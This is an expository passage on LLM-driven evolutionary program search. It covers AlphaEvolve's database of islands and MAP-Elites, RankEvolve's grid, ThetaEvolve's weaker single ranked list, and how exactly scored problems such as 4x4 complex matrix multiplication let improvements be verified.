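*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that also keeps many programs. The system picks a parent program, along with several others as inspiration, and asks language models to change the parent. It runs and scores the new program, and adds it to a database if it is promising. The database combines two older ideas: separate populations called islands, and the MAP-Elites method.

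*RankEvolve* (2026), a project on search algorithms, uses the same combination. Each of its islands has a grid that sorts programs by their length and how much they differ from the others. A new program enters a cell if the cell is empty or the program already there scores lower. This is still a keep-if-better rule, but a program competes only with the one in the same cell. From time to time, the best programs move to neighbouring islands.

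*ThetaEvolve* (2025) replaced the islands and the grid in a similar system with a single list ordered by score, and got noticeably weaker results. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeping programs that were not the best overall helped.

AlphaEvolve has an advantage over autoresearch in many of its mathematical problems because the score is exact. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. A computer can check that the method is correct and count the multiplications, so luck cannot make a useless change look like an improvement. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

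For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and the single best mathematical object found so far. Each program is a search method that has a limited time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve that object. Early methods tend to make large gains from a simple start, while later ones make fine adjustments, so a later method may do worse than an early one if both start from scratch. The objects, however, have fixed scores, so each new best object is better than the last.
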